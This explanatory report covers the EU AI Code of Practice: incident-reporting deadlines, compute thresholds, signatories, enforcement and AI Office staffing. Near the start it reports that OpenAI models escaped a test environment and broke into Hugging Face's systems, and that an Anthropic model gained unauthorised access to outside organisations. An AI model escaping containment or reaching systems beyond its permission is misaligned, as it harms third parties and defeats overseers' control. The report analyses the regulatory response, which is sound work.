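Commitment 9 sets the deadline for a first report by the type of harm. A company has two days if its model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report covers the harm, the events that led to it and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause can come later.

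In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its models' role on 21 July (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had signed the code, so the five-day limit applied if this was a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI had learned of its models' role only on 21 July, its first report would have been due by 26 July. It probably knew somewhat earlier, which would make the deadline earlier too.

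After a first report on 26 July, OpenAI would have owed an update by 23 August, another by 20 September, and so on every four weeks until it had resolved the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm as far as possible and acted to assess and reduce the related risks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The company therefore has considerable control over when the final report is due, although it must keep sending updates until the incident is resolved.

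Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch report in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (October 2026) that OpenAI did inform the AI Office. They do not say when it did so or what it disclosed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the five-day limit. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked both companies for more. In Anthropic's separate case, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

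Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Incident reports under the code go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to members of Parliament, so OpenAI may have filed one without Benifei knowing. But his complaint shows how little the arrangement does to inform anyone else.

The AI Act itself may not have required a report. Its definition of a serious incident covers the other harms in Commitment 9 but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch explain that lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. The only harm in the definition that could plausibly fit the Hugging Face breach is harm to property, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The code and the Commission's guidelines both add serious cybersecurity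 breaches. Neither is binding, but Bastians and Herbosch think the addition fits the purpose of the reporting duty, which is to keep the regulator informed about systemic risks. They read it as covering attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

Another difficulty is that the Act mainly applies to models on the EU market, and the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the break-in at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident under the reporting duty, including the internal model's part. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI might have had no clear duty to report. As MLex (2026) notes, the Act exempts research and testing before release but not testing in the real world,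 and it is unclear whether the exemption applies when a model gets out of a supposedly closed test.

OpenAI's reporting on other incidents has been uneven. When asked about a May incident involving a German website, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the Commission had received an incident report from the company, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But OpenAI filed no formal report on another May incident, which affected the software registry RubyGems. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company, a spokesperson said in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

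Bastians and Herbosch suspect that legal uncertainty partly explains the missing report. They want the AI Office to amend its guidelines to confirm that attacks by models count as serious incidents, and to clarify whether companies must report near misses. Under the code, companies include data on near misses in a report only when the near misses seem connected to a serious incident.

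## What the drafters asked of the Commission and what followed

On 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the code, Anderljung and the eight other drafters issued a joint statement, which the Future of Life Institute hosts next to the text of their chapter. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and thought it could become a starting point for global standards. Most of the statement covers what the Commission still had to do, because the drafters saw the code as only one part of a wider system of regulation.

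Anderljung does not appear to have commented on the code by name since then, so this joint statement is the best available evidence of Anderljung's view of it.

### Reviews and guidance

The drafters wanted the Commission to present a process for updating the code on the same day the code was published. They suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, so that companies would know when the rules might change. Independent experts would contribute, but the reviews need not be as thorough as the original nine-month drafting process. In "very rare and exceptional cases" there could also be emergency updates that took effect immediately.

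The drafters got the review schedule they asked for. The European Commission (2025) promised to review the code at least every two years, which means by July 2027 if the two years run from publication. The Commission does not seem to have created an emergency procedure for updates. One would be hard to fit into a voluntary code, because signatories decide whether to sign any new text the Commission sends them and can withdraw from the code at any time. An immediate update would therefore work only if companies had agreed in advance to accept it.

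The drafters also asked the AI Office to keep explaining how to comply as the technology changed. The signatories now have a task force for this, which the AI Office chairs. It first met on 30 January 2026 to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*. The European Commission's report on Commitment 8 is the kind of guidance the drafters wanted, but it came out more than fifteen months after the code.

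### How many companies the rules should cover

The drafters wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and they said they had repeatedly told the AI Office so. A large company can afford outside evaluators, a separate risk executive and a new report every six months. The same rules would be a much heavier burden on a small company whose model was well behind the best models.

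The Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations determines, in the first instance, which companies have these duties. The drafters accepted that it may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it. But the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the threshold has stayed the same. At that rate, the world's largest training run grows tenfold in about eighteen months, so models well behind the frontier also exceed the threshold, and more of them do so each year.

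In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how quickly this would happen. Iyngkarran Kumar did the work as a fellow at GovAI, where Sam Manning is a researcher, and they thank Anderljung among others for feedback. They first projected the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This was an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

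Finally, they divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when roughly 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
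|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of new models each year rises along with the running total. Going by the medians, about 22 models would cross the present threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

The method has had only a weak test. It reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning had built it with data from those years. Its figure for 2024 was close to the 24 models counted, though the researchers had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value. Their database leaves out obscure models, which makes the forecast too low. On the other hand, the forecast may overstate how many models the Act covers, because some will never be on sale in the EU, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose.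 The Act might also cover companies that modify someone else's model, a question that Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Anderljung examined in a separate paper.

The drafters wrote that there could be "hundreds of such models within a few years", without naming their source. That is at the high end of what Kumar and Manning expected. The forecast is for the number of models, while the drafters' figure of 5 to 15 is for providers, and one large company may release several models a year. So the forecast is good evidence that the threshold will stop singling out the most advanced models, but it does not show how many companies will have models above it.

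### Four ways to narrow the scope

The drafters named four tools the Commission could use, the simplest of which is a higher threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold regularly. They favoured raising the threshold to 10^26, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

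Raising the threshold once, to 10^26, would give the Commission two years before it faced the same problem again. On Kumar and Manning's figures, the higher threshold would cover 81 models by the end of 2028, about as many as the present one covers at the end of 2026. The Act gives no formula for adjusting the threshold.

A threshold could instead move with the largest model. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Such a rule fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. It fits some of the dangers less well, since a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after a competitor trains a bigger one. Companies would also find it harder to plan, because the threshold would depend on training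 runs that their rivals rarely describe in detail.

Any threshold of this kind depends on compute being a good guide to capability, and compute is becoming a worse one. Erben and colleagues point out that models now become more capable by reasoning for longer before they answer, which happens after training, and by learning from data that other models generate. Better algorithms also produce the same capability with less compute. If the Commission raised the threshold a lot, it could miss a very capable model that a company had trained efficiently, and would then have to designate that model individually.

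The drafters' second tool was a "rapid and reliable" way for a company to contest the presumption that its model has systemic risk. The Act already lets companies contest it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that to be classified this way, a model must not only have high-impact capabilities but also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. If so, even the maker of an advanced model could have grounds for an exemption. A faster procedure would be fairer to companies with large but unremarkable models, but the AI Office would have to examine every case with few staff.

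Testing capabilities directly would be closest to what the Act is meant to measure, but a company can do this only once there is a model to test, whereas it can estimate compute before training starts. Criteria other than compute could also cover more models, when the drafters wanted to cover fewer. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein design model, although its training used only about a tenth of the threshold. Another study for the Commission proposed counting a model's reach, which could increase the number of regulated companies, as CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes.

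The last tool was a statement of enforcement priorities limiting the duties to frontier-specific risks. This would be quick because it needs no change to the law, but it would give companies the least certainty, since their legal duties would stay the same and the Commission could change its priorities later. Organisations that wanted more attention to fundamental rights would probably also object. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed threats to fundamental rights among the risks these providers must address, without the drafters' qualification.

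The Commission would probably come closest to the drafters' aim by raising the threshold, fixing a date for the next review, and individually designating capable models that fall below the threshold. It can change the threshold by a delegated act, a legal measure that doesn't require reopening the AI Act, but it has been slow to do so.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported at the end of July 2025 that the Commission planned to brief member states in September on an update to the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the nine drafters, supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note in February 2026 made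 a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The July 2026 amendments to the Act were another opportunity to change the threshold, but the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions no such change. The threshold appears to have still been 10^25 in December 2026. There is also no public sign of a faster way to contest the presumption.

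### Whistleblowers, foresight and work abroad

The Commission acted fastest on whistleblowing. At the end of November 2025, less than five months after the statement, it launched a secure reporting channel within the AI Office. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it, anonymously if they wish and in any official EU language (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The drafters had also wanted its users to have the same rights as people who report to a national authority, including deadlines for a reply and clear rules on going public or revealing trade secrets. It is unclear whether users of the channel have these rights.

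The drafters asked for a technical foresight unit because of what they had seen while working with the AI Office. They praised its staff but wrote that constant urgent deadlines made it "nobody's job" to follow frontier developments and work out their implications for the Office. The Commission does not appear to have created such a unit. It has set up a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before August 2026, and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The panel can alert the Commission to a model that may deserve designation, which is part of what the drafters wanted. But its members are outside experts, and Abate's role is to support scientific work on models, including testing and evaluation.

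The Commission has been active internationally, at least politically. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatory countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, promised to keep seeking a global agreement despite American resistance. The drafters had asked more specifically for the AI Office to use what it learns from companies' risk reports in its work with other governments. Any such use has not been made public.

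### Who signed the code

The AI Office and the AI Board found the code adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must show by other means that it follows the rules on transparency and copyright. The total is a poor measure of how far the drafters' chapter reaches, because any provider of general-purpose models may sign, including those with no model in the systemic-risk class. The absence of Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot matters more.

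Meta confirmed in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Kaplan was right about some measures, such as compulsory outside evaluation, which the Act leaves open. But Meta can comply with Article 55 without following the code.

Companies that do not sign will probably have more work to do. The European Commission expects them to explain how their measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing those measures with the code point by point, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* said that the Commission had first offered signatories their lenient first year in private meetings and admitted it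 only after the press found out.

Even some signatories were unenthusiastic. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had, but that the Act and the code could still slow AI development in Europe. The comparison with the early drafts suggests that companies won some of the changes they wanted, but doesn't show which ones. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that the rules would remain controversial as other countries moved away from strict regulation, but said they still held useful lessons for governments elsewhere.

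### Enforcement and staffing

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena sets out. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

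On 24 August the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that the requests show the Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider under these rules by early December.

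Shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups sent it a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The Commission also had reason to be careful. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". By October, according to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, was complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

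Staffing limits what the AI Office can do. The drafters wanted 100 people in its AI Safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They also wanted the Commission to recruit more like Britain's AI Security Institute, which approaches leading researchers directly, hires quickly and pays well above normal government salaries.

A Commission official told Soares that the safety unit had 38 people in July 2026 and the whole AI Office had 145. Touzet estimated that about 35 people worked on enforcement, and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would achieve some of the narrowing the drafters had asked for, without changing the threshold.

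The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office in 2027, if the EU budget allows. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the Commission expects to divide about 40 new positions between the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, and has advertised contract jobs in both. There is no sign that the Commission has adopted the British pay or hiring methods. Even if all 38 posts went to the safety unit, it would have 76 people, about three-quarters of what the drafters had asked for.
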